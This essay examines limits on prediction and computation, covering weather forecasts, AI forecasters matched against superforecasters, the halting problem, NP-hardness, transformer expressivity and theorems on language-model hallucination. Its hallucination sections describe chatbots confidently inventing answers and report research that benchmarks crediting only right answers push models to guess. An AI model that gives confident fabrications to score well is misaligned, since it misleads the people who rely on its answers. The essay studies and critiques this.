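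Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a weather model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They ran it from the recorded state of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with what had happened, and calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error. They made those changes and repeated the process over longer and longer periods. Across 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. When they adjusted the starting states of a smaller set of forecasts over 32 days, the forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and still had some skill at 33 days.

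These were forecasts of past weather, and finding the right starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Much of the tuning probably made up for faults in GraphCast, since the same starting states reduced the errors of another model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%. GraphCast also worked on a grid with points about 110 kilometres apart, too coarse to show individual storms, so it may leave out the fast-growing errors that concerned Lorenz. Vonich and Hakim limit their conclusions to large-scale weather and leave open whether anyone could find such starting states in time for a real forecast. Still, the experiment makes the two-week limit seem less certain, at least for large-scale patterns.

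### AI forecasters and the best people

Forecasters of elections, wars and interest rates have no equations to work from. The usual standard of comparison is the *superforecaster*, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In spring 2026, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute expected AI to match superforecasters around November.

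It happened sooner. In July the institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that it could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people bet on events. AI had already caught up on the other kind of question, which the test generates automatically from sources such as economic statistics.

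Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). The human scores date from 2024, and the institute itself warns about their age. They come from individuals who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, though research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment also points out that ForecastBench showed GPT-4.5 the current market prices and that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August. Among those with enough settled market questions to judge, 442 did worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably did better. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters. One would expect these results if market prices were already near the limit, but also from a test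 on which copying the price is the safest policy.

A live tournament avoids the problem of old human scores. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which has hundreds of entrants, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. As recently as the second quarter of 2025, a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten a team of the best bots by a wide margin, according to the review *AI forecasting in 2026*. The Hindustan Times also describes a firm, FutureSearch, whose portfolio had grown by 6% since June through bets on questions where its AI's forecasts differed from the market's. This hints that market prices contain errors an AI can detect, though three months of gains could be luck.

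Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. He was less sure about conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), on which AI had done significantly worse about a year earlier, and about forecasts decades ahead, which take too long to check. Both human and AI forecasters have done embarrassingly badly at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best of them gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics that includes the Riemann hypothesis, within the year.

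### Are people already near the limit?

In April 2025, before AI had caught up with people at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that it would not get far ahead of them. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They wrote that machines can far outperform people at chess because human limits such as speed matter so much there, but they thought few real-world tasks were like that. They expected forecasting to have a high irreducible error, with people already close to it. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

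They assert in their essay that people are near the limit, but they don't measure how near. Alexander discusses some evidence for a limit in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026). Daniel Reeves, a co-author of a 2010 study, points to its finding that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. If a crowd with money at stake could barely improve on a simple formula, perhaps little further improvement was possible.

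Alexander answers that sports are a poor guide because leagues use measures such as salary caps to keep results uncertain. In the sports data, markets beat always guessing 50% by 0.04 Brier points. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world affairs, the professionals beat it by 0.13. The sports figure therefore can't be applied to politics, but this comparison doesn't show how much the professionals could still improve. Many political questions are easy, such as his example of whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, and easy questions improve everyone's score.

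Alexander has a better argument from the history of human forecasters. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, so ordinary forecasters had been far from the limit of how well anyone can forecast. Alexander adds that Samotsvety, a team of unusually strong forecasters, has since consistently beaten ordinary superforecasters. If the best people keep finding ways to improve, it would be odd for the limit to be exactly where they are now. He estimates a 70% chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people, but says that the reference points on the scale he uses are partly rough guesses.

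*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, because they predicted that AI would not meaningfully exceed trained people, and ForecastBench shows only that AI has matched them. But their prediction also relied on human performance being essentially at the limit, and the history of superforecasters is evidence against that. Their view would be favoured if AI's scores levelled off over the next year or two on questions as hard as today's, and refuted if the scores kept improving.

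### Raising the limit

An extra fact cannot increase irreducible error, because a predictor can ignore it, and a relevant fact reduces that error. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues that tried to predict who would have or adopt a child. A small survey produced better predictions than government registers covering the whole population, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Births remained hard to predict from either source.

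New information can also come from existing material that nobody could previously analyse. Children in a British study of people born in 1958 wrote essays, and decades later *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) found that language models could predict the children's cognitive ability and education from them.

AI's recent success at forecasting world events may likewise come partly from having more information than people, in which case a person with the same information could do better too. A forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the firm's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopia's election board for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. He says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.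 Another firm, Mantic, gives its AI paywalled specialist data.

Waiting is another way to gain information. A prediction of Bella's grades made after her father's death could have taken the death into account, but would have left less time to help her. The same trade-off applies to any forecast meant to guide a decision.

A few outcomes seem impossible to predict with certainty, whatever information a forecaster has. According to standard quantum mechanics, no measurement could reveal when a particular radioactive atom will decay, so a forecaster can know only the odds. Nobody knows how much of the error in predicting people's lives is unavoidable in this way. Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody could know, because that would require showing that no better measurement or model remained to be found. They recommend that researchers speak only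 of how predictable an outcome is with current data and technology.

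## Problems that computation cannot settle, or cannot settle in time

Mathematicians have proved that no program can answer certain kinds of question in every case, whereas nobody can rule out that a better survey would make people's lives more predictable. The proofs apply to whole classes of question, but people often mistake them for proofs about each question in the class.

### The halting problem

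Some programs finish, and others run forever, often because of a programming mistake. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

Suppose a program H could always predict correctly whether any given program would stop on any given input. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes the text of any program P and uses H to predict whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H predicts that P would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H predicts that P would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts. H is wrong in either case, so no program can always make this prediction correctly.

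The proof makes no assumption about how H works, so it applies to a neural network as much as to any other program. *Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can decide, for every program, whether that program correctly identifies prime numbers. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "while", which a program can easily check.

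### Checkers that can answer "don't know"

Turing's theorem does not make any particular program's behaviour unknowable. A program that counts down from ten to zero will obviously stop. Other cases depend on deep mathematics. A computer can test one version of the Riemann hypothesis one whole number at a time, so a program could check each number in turn and stop if it found an exception. For more than 160 years nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. The computer-checked proof that Alpöge released in November 2026 shows that it will not.

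Programs called termination checkers settle many practical cases. A common method is to look for a quantity that shrinks at every step and cannot shrink forever, such as the number in a countdown. In the 2000s, Microsoft researchers used a checker called Terminator on Windows device drivers, the programs that connect the operating system to hardware. Lean normally rejects a definition that refers to itself unless the computation is shown to end, either by an automatic check or by a proof the author supplies. A termination checker can avoid wrong answers entirely if it is allowed to answer "don't know".

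Mohsin and colleagues prove that a language model forced to answer yes or no to halting questions must be wrong on infinitely many of them. If it were wrong on only finitely many, someone could solve the halting problem by looking up the correct answers to those in a table and using the model for the rest. The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply to a model that may decline to answer. Infinitely many errors can also be rare in practice, just as there are infinitely many multiples of a billion but people seldom encounter one. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes this kind of reply to computability arguments about language models.

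A checker that never approves a faulty program will also fail to approve some sound ones, however much anyone improves it. This limit is permanent, but programmers can often avoid it by changing the task, for example by writing in a restricted style that the checker can follow. They can also find out whether a program will stop within a minute by running it for a minute.

### Hard problems with easy cases

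Some problems are solvable in principle but may take too long to solve. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" here means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most researchers believe that no quick method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. This would follow from P ≠ NP, a conjecture that nobody has proved.

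A standard example is *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can each be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but programs rarely need to try them all. If the formula is a list of conditions that each involve at most two variables, a simple method solves the problem quickly at any size. Engineers routinely use satisfiability programs on formulas with a million variables or more, because formulas that describe real circuits and software have a structure that the programs can use. The same programs can fail on formulas of a few hundred variables constructed to be hard.

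The *travelling salesperson problem* asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. A method from 1962 builds the shortest one from the best partial routes in roughly 400 million steps, which takes a modern computer a few seconds. That method would take far too long for a thousand cities, but in 2006 researchers using better methods found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip.

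NP-hardness describes a problem's worst cases, so proving it gives little information about the cases that arise in practice. Ciphers need a stronger kind of hardness, because a cipher that was hard to break only in rare cases would be useless. When an exact solution would take too long, an approximate one may be enough. For example, a delivery company can usually accept a route 1% longer than the shortest one.

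### How much can a language model compute?

The limits so far apply to every computer. In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models have a much lower one. A transformer does a fixed amount of arithmetic on a prompt of a given length, however hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka found that a Llama model with three billion parameters always performed about 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. They estimate roughly N² × d operations for a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers.

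"Hallucination Stations" (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) concludes that a model cannot correctly do a task that needs more steps than the model itself performs. Its theorem is that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, where n is smaller than the length of the prompt. The proof cites the *time hierarchy theorem* of Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), which shows that computers can solve some problems only when given more time. The paper adds that a model also cannot check another model's work on such tasks, since checking can be as hard as doing. Its definition of hallucination includes correct answers if the model did not carry out the task properly.

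Some of their examples do not work. They say that a model cannot count the strings of k tokens that can be made from a set of n tokens, because there are n^k of them, but a model can count them without listing them. For strings of 20 tokens made from a set of two, it can double 1 twenty times and get 1,048,576. Another of their examples is multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers), which takes n³ steps by the schoolbook method. A prompt containing both grids has at least 2n² tokens, so N², the square of the prompt's length, is at least 4n⁴, and the task fits within their own bound. They also assume that checking whether a travelling salesperson's route is the shortest requires comparing it with every other route.

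A more serious problem is that the bound limits the computation used to produce each token, and a model can write many tokens before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its own text as working memory. Researchers call this written reasoning *chain of thought*.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys how written reasoning changes what a transformer can compute. Without it, a transformer must compute its answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, this limits it to problems that a very shallow circuit can solve. Such a circuit probably cannot determine whether a route along one-way streets leads from one place to another, though nobody has proved this. With enough written reasoning, a transformer can compute anything that a *Turing machine*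 can. A Turing machine is Turing's simple model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time.

The transformer imitates the Turing machine by writing down each of its steps. To work out what is on the current square, the transformer adds up the machine's past moves to find its position, looks back for the last time the machine was there, and reads what the machine wrote. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the number of written steps needed is at most proportional to the number of steps the machine takes. A transformer that writes about n³ tokens can therefore do a task that takes a Turing machine n³ steps, which contradicts Sikka and Sikka's theorem as they state it.

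Sikka and Sikka expected this reply. They doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, partly because the basic operation is unchanged and partly because the number of tokens allowed for reasoning is far too small for many tasks. The first reason fails because an ordinary computer's basic operation is also very limited. The second has some force. For an input of 1,000 items, n³ is a billion tokens, and Merrill and Sabharwal themselves thought that generating that many with a large model would probably be impractical. Real models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, whereas the theorems assume no such limit. The theorems also show only that suitable parameters exist, and training may not find them, as it did not for the small transformer that failed to learn multiplication.

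As evidence, Sikka and Sikka cite a 2025 study in which Apple researchers tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. They take it to show that reasoning models collapse when problems become complex enough. The shortest solution for 12 disks takes 4,095 moves. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, concedes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that writing out such a solution could exceed the output limits of some models. He calls this objection a "partial truth" that does not explain all the results. Even so, failures under a fixed output limit depend on the length of the answer as well as on reasoning, and developers can raise the limit.

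*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves the part of Sikka and Sikka's intuition that is correct. If the number of written steps allowed grows in proportion to the input length n, transformers cannot solve some problems that they could solve if it grew as n^1.01. The same is true at higher limits, so no limit of this kind is enough for every solvable problem. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that ordinary computers also need more time for some problems.

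Tools offer a more efficient way around the limit on tokens. One of Sikka and Sikka's examples is finding the shortest paths between all pairs of places in a network, which takes about n³ steps for n places by a standard method. A model can write a program for this in a few lines, however many places there are, and have a computer run it. For a thousand places, the billion or so steps take an ordinary laptop a few seconds. Sikka and Sikka accept that combined systems can do more than a single model, but their theorem also covers agents, which usually have tools. An agent may still choose the wrong program or miscopy its output, but those are current limits. The computation available to it is subject only to the limits that apply to any computer.

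### Can a machine learn to behave like a person?

Even if a transformer could in principle compute whatever a human mind does, training might never find the right parameters. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved something close to this in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*. They say that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so any AI built in the near future can be at best a decoy.

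In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data and can use any learning method she likes. Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and is drawn from a distribution D. She must find a program, no longer than a set length, that picks suitable behaviour more often than chance would. The required advantage can be very small, so the task looks easy.

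Van Rooij and colleagues then connect this task to a problem already known to be NP-hard. Someone receives sample questions with their yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a method that always learned to beat chance whenever a good program existed, she could solve this problem by running the method on the samples and checking whether it succeeded. They conclude that her method cannot be efficient unless a widely held conjecture like P ≠ NP is false.

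Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that this argument uses D in two senses. In the informal account, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists already accepted. Human behaviour has much structure (people who play chess mostly make legal moves), so a method might learn it while failing on distributions unrelated to people.

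Guerzhoy argues that if the proof worked, one could replace human behaviour with the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and prove that no program could learn to classify them. Programs have done so since 2012. The same reasoning would even prove that no program could learn to tell whether a picture is brighter than average grey. The mistake is like concluding that one particular formula is hard to solve because satisfiability is hard in general.

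Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and an argument that learning this behaviour in particular is hard. Guerzhoy considers basing that argument on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Someone who encrypts messages with a secret key, for example, produces output that no program could learn to predict without the key. But nobody would call a program less human-like for failing to predict those messages, and it is not clear that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. Guerzhoy claims only that the proof leaves open whether learning human behaviour is feasible. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem more cautiously, as a result that holds "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Learning works in practice because of such assumptions,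 which developers make when they choose designs that suit their data.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues from evolution that if no physical process could feasibly produce beings with human-level language, then either P equals NP or the appearance of people on Earth was almost impossibly lucky. This is a good objection to the claim that human-level systems are intractable to create by any means. It is weaker against the narrower claim about learning from examples of human behaviour, because evolution worked differently, without such examples. Guerzhoy also finds that many sceptical arguments about language models, including some that seem to be about what the models can compute, depend on what they can learn from a feasible amount of data. For such arguments, experiments are more informative than the existing theorems.

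### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A theorem presented at the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC) avoids that kind of gap, because its authors define their terms exactly. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. The system receives problems of some kind and either answers each one or abstains. They define the properties as follows:

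- A system is *accurate* if it never gives a false answer. If it uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if, for every problem that a person can solve with a proof, it has at least some chance of solving the problem too.

Suppose an AI system, A, is meant to determine whether a program finishes on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, G, whose input is the text of a program P and a record of A examining P. G first checks that the record is genuine, meaning that A could have gone through exactly those steps. If it is genuine and ends with A concluding that P always finishes, G runs P on G's own input and returns a different result. Otherwise G stops at once.

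If A is accurate, G always finishes, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always finishes. Anyone who trusts A can therefore prove in a few lines that G always finishes. But A cannot reach that conclusion itself. If it did, someone could give G its own text together with a record of A reaching the conclusion, and G would have to return a result different from its own, which is impossible. So an accurate A must abstain on whether G always finishes.

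The system could follow the same reasoning and prove that G finishes if A is accurate. But if it then answered that G finishes, it would no longer be accurate, because G would run itself endlessly on that record. Training a new version of A to handle G does not help, because the new version has its own G.

The result also covers planning and finding routes through networks, and it has a time-limited version. For any time limit T, people can give a short proof that some program will not stop within T steps, but an accurate, trusted system must run for nearly T steps to find this out. Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to checking whether a program ever does something harmful, and to systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers. Every probabilistic system must abstain on some program that provably finishes at least 99% of the time, even if its probabilities need only be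 within 25 percentage points of the truth.

These limits are permanent but narrow. By this definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it fails on a single contrived problem, and Panigrahy and Sharan say that it could still solve a vast number of interesting ones. The problem they construct is hard only for the system it is about. A second AI system that assumed the first was accurate could solve it just as a person does. The person's proof depends on the same assumption, and if A is not accurate, G may never finish. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people reason better than machines, and they distinguish their result from the older argument by J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose that people can see mathematical truths that no machine can prove.

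The theorem does not apply to most of today's language models because they are not accurate in this sense. A model that chooses its tokens at random from the likely ones usually has some small chance of giving a wrong answer. The theorem does not settle how much such a model could do for someone who can accept one error in a million answers.

### A Gödel-style claim about language models

Panigrahy and Sharan adapted their proof from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a program, and is strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved from it. People have often tried to turn this into a limit on AI. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues that every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system that works by rules on symbols has at least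 one theorem it cannot produce on its own, the one that states its limits. He applies this to AI and concludes that such a system can understand its limits only if someone outside tells it about them.

Buono's argument has two mathematical problems. He states that a program can decide whether a system can derive a given statement, because it can list all the derivations. This search will eventually find a derivation if one exists, but it may never end if none does. No program can decide this in general for a coherent system strong enough to meet his own conditions, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. He also states his result for every finite system regardless of its expressive power, although his main theorem applies only to systems that are expressive enough.

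The unprovable statement in Gödel's theorem is not a general description of the system's limits. The usual axioms of arithmetic can prove a theorem about their own limits, namely that if they are consistent, Gödel's statement has no proof from them. But if they are consistent, they cannot prove their own consistency.

The step to language models is weaker still, because writing a sentence is not the same as proving it, and a model can write that there are things it cannot prove. Buono concedes in an appendix that a model may contradict itself from one prompt to the next, and that practical models probably do not meet his condition on expressive power. He therefore applies the claim to a language model combined with a proof checker such as Lean's. Gödel's theorem does apply to the checker's logic, but it applies in the same way when a mathematician writes the proofs, and Buono accepts that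 people face the same limit. If neither a statement nor its negation follows from the checker's axioms, even a better model cannot get the checker to accept a proof of either. The only options are to add an axiom, which people would need reasons to believe, or to leave the question unanswered.

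## False statements of fact

A proof checker rejects a false proof, but nothing comparable checks most of what a language model writes about the world. Models sometimes hallucinate, producing falsehoods that sound plausible and confident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer. (PGGB can stand for the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

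Developers train a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to answer questions helpfully and, ideally, truthfully. Mathematicians have proved that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the text contains none. This result doesn't establish whether post-training can remove them.

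### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern could reveal. An example is what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday, unlike the fact that 17 is less than 252,395, which anyone who knows how numbers work can tell.

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to *calibrated* language models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated in their sense if, for example, the statements it has a one-in-a-million chance of writing each make up, on average, one in a million of the statements in the kind of text it learned from. Pretraining pushes a model towards this, because a good predictor of text has to match how often things occur in it.

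They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%, a model's rate of false statements is at least

one-off share − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents and the one-off share is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n. One-off facts matter because of a method of estimation that Alan Turing devised. Take any statement out of the training data and compare it with what is left. It will be new if it appeared only once. The share of one-off statements therefore estimates how much of any further text would consist of facts the model has never seen.

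Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of any further birthday statements would concern people whose birthdays are missing from the data. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must also concern such people, but the model can only guess their birthdays, and it will be right about once in 365 tries. So about 20% of the birthdays it states will be wrong. Almost every country's capital is mentioned many times in the data, so models rarely get capitals wrong.

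The 20% is an approximation, and the 2023 formula does not guarantee it. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the third term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which is too large for the formula to give a useful bound. Kalai and colleagues proved a sharper version in 2025, which also covers questions from users and the answer "I don't know". Its corresponding term is 2/364. With 100 million statements, a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, and some training method would keep the error rate to about 20.1%.

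The theorem assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one fact. Real training text contains errors, which would probably make hallucination worse. The theorem's definition of hallucination also does not depend on truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in this framework is anything the source of the training text might contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. This makes little difference for birthdays, since a guessed date is nearly always false as well.

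Miao and Kearns (2025) studied the relationship experimentally in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. The strength of each term varied so much with the type of model, its size and the data that they gave up estimating exact coefficients and described only the general pattern. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining which facts models get wrong than for predicting how many.

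Kalai and Vempala's analysis also shows that some notorious errors were avoidable. Lawyers had to pay a $5,000 fine for citing court cases that a model had invented, and models have often invented academic papers too. But Kalai and Vempala note that even a paper nobody cites usually appears in several places, such as its authors' web pages and publication indexes, so their theorem gives no reason why a model should invent papers. They suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause, which would make this a current limit.

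### Writing statements and sorting them

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper explains errors more generally by connecting two tasks, writing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a pile of statements in which half are true and come from the training text, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can be turned into a sorter for this pile. The sorter accepts a statement if the model would write it with a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. The researchers prove that

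error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a measure of miscalibration. It compares how much of the model's own writing and how much of the training text lies above the cutoff.

Suppose the sorter accepts 10% of the falsehoods. The model writes each of these with a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 10% of its writing. Suppose the sorter also rejects 10% of the true statements. If the model is calibrated, about 10% of its writing must also fall below the cutoff. Nearly all of that writing is false, because there are few true statements and each one below the cutoff has a probability of at most 1/E. The model's writing is therefore false about 20% of the time, twice the sorter's error rate of 10%.

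A pretrained model will make errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals the birthday of someone who never appears in the training data. A classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones could only guess whether a given date was right, so nearly every date the model writes for such people will be wrong. These errors don't depend on the transformer architecture or on writing one token at a time. Removing errors from the training text would not prevent them, and neither would adding examples of people admitting that they do not know.

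The theorem allows a model to avoid errors if δ, which measures miscalibration, is large. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated, because people do not write "I don't know" that often. Calibration here concerns how often a model writes something, not whether its stated confidence is accurate, so a chatbot could be badly calibrated in this sense and still be honest about its uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining.

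### Tests that reward a guess

Post-training may be able to remove these errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that they have lasted because of the tests developers use to compare models. They looked at ten popular tests, including SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave credit only for right answers, not for "I don't know". The tenth allowed partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. When a test credits only right answers, guessing someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while leaving the answer blank has no chance, so a developer who picks the version of a model with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses.

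The researchers propose charging for wrong answers and telling the model the price. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the confidence a model should have before it answers. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points, so guessing pays only above 75% confidence. (The 2025 paper misprints this cost as 2, and the 2026 paper has it right.) The table gives the expected score from answering at three levels of confidence.

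| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% confident | 80% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers. Stating the penalty in the question is new, and it lets a model guess freely when the penalty is small and decline to answer when it is large. The right penalty depends on the use, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift.

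In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. When the questions stated no penalty for wrong answers, this method reduced both wrong and right answers, so accuracy fell. When each question stated how it would be scored, the method raised every model's score at every penalty.

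The models were overconfident in the same experiment. Without the double check, all four scored below zero when the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, so each would have done better by declining every question. With a 3-point penalty, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

This is good evidence that ordinary scoring penalises a method that reduces errors. It is weaker evidence that scoring is why hallucination has persisted, since the experiment does not show developers rejecting such methods. Overconfidence could also continue if the tests changed, because a model that misjudges its chances of being right will still guess when it should not.

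### A world built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model of any design can be free of hallucination. Their proof, like Turing's proof about halting, constructs a case in which the program's answer is wrong.

We can number all the possible questions and all the language models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model. We can then define the right answer to question 1 as one that model 1 doesn't give, the right answer to question 2 as one that neither model 1 nor model 2 gives, and so on. Model 7 is therefore wrong about question 7 and every question after it. In the same way, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

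The proof's weakness is that it defines the right answers to contradict the models. If question 7 is "What is the capital of France?" and model 7 answers "Paris", then Paris is wrong by definition. The theorem shows that for any model there is some conceivable set of right answers on which it would fail. It does not show that any particular model gets real-world answers wrong, since nobody chose those answers to contradict a model. Because Xu and colleagues regard the formal world of the proof as part of the real world, they conclude that models must hallucinate there too, but this does not follow. Van Rooij and colleagues' proof about human-like AI has a similar gap, since what it proves about handling every possible distribution need not hold for the distribution of human behaviour alone.

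Mohsin and colleagues repeat the argument in their survey and acknowledge that it assumes a set of right answers defined outside the list of models. If those answers contradict only one model, another program could get every question right by running that model and changing its answers.

The proof also assumes that a model learns only from questions paired with answers, and that it answers every question. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem does not apply to a model that can consult a database or search engine, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that any model that answers a question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world, which is also true of any person who answers a question.

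Some of their other examples are problems that no program can always solve, or that take too long to solve. A model can decline to answer them, just as a termination checker can.

### Declining to answer and looking things up

Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not rule out these remedies either. In the birthday example, a model that stated the dates it had seen and declined the rest would give the right date about 80% of the time and never a wrong one. It would no longer be calibrated in their sense, but its users would not mind. Kalai and Vempala wrote in 2023 that their result should not be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable.

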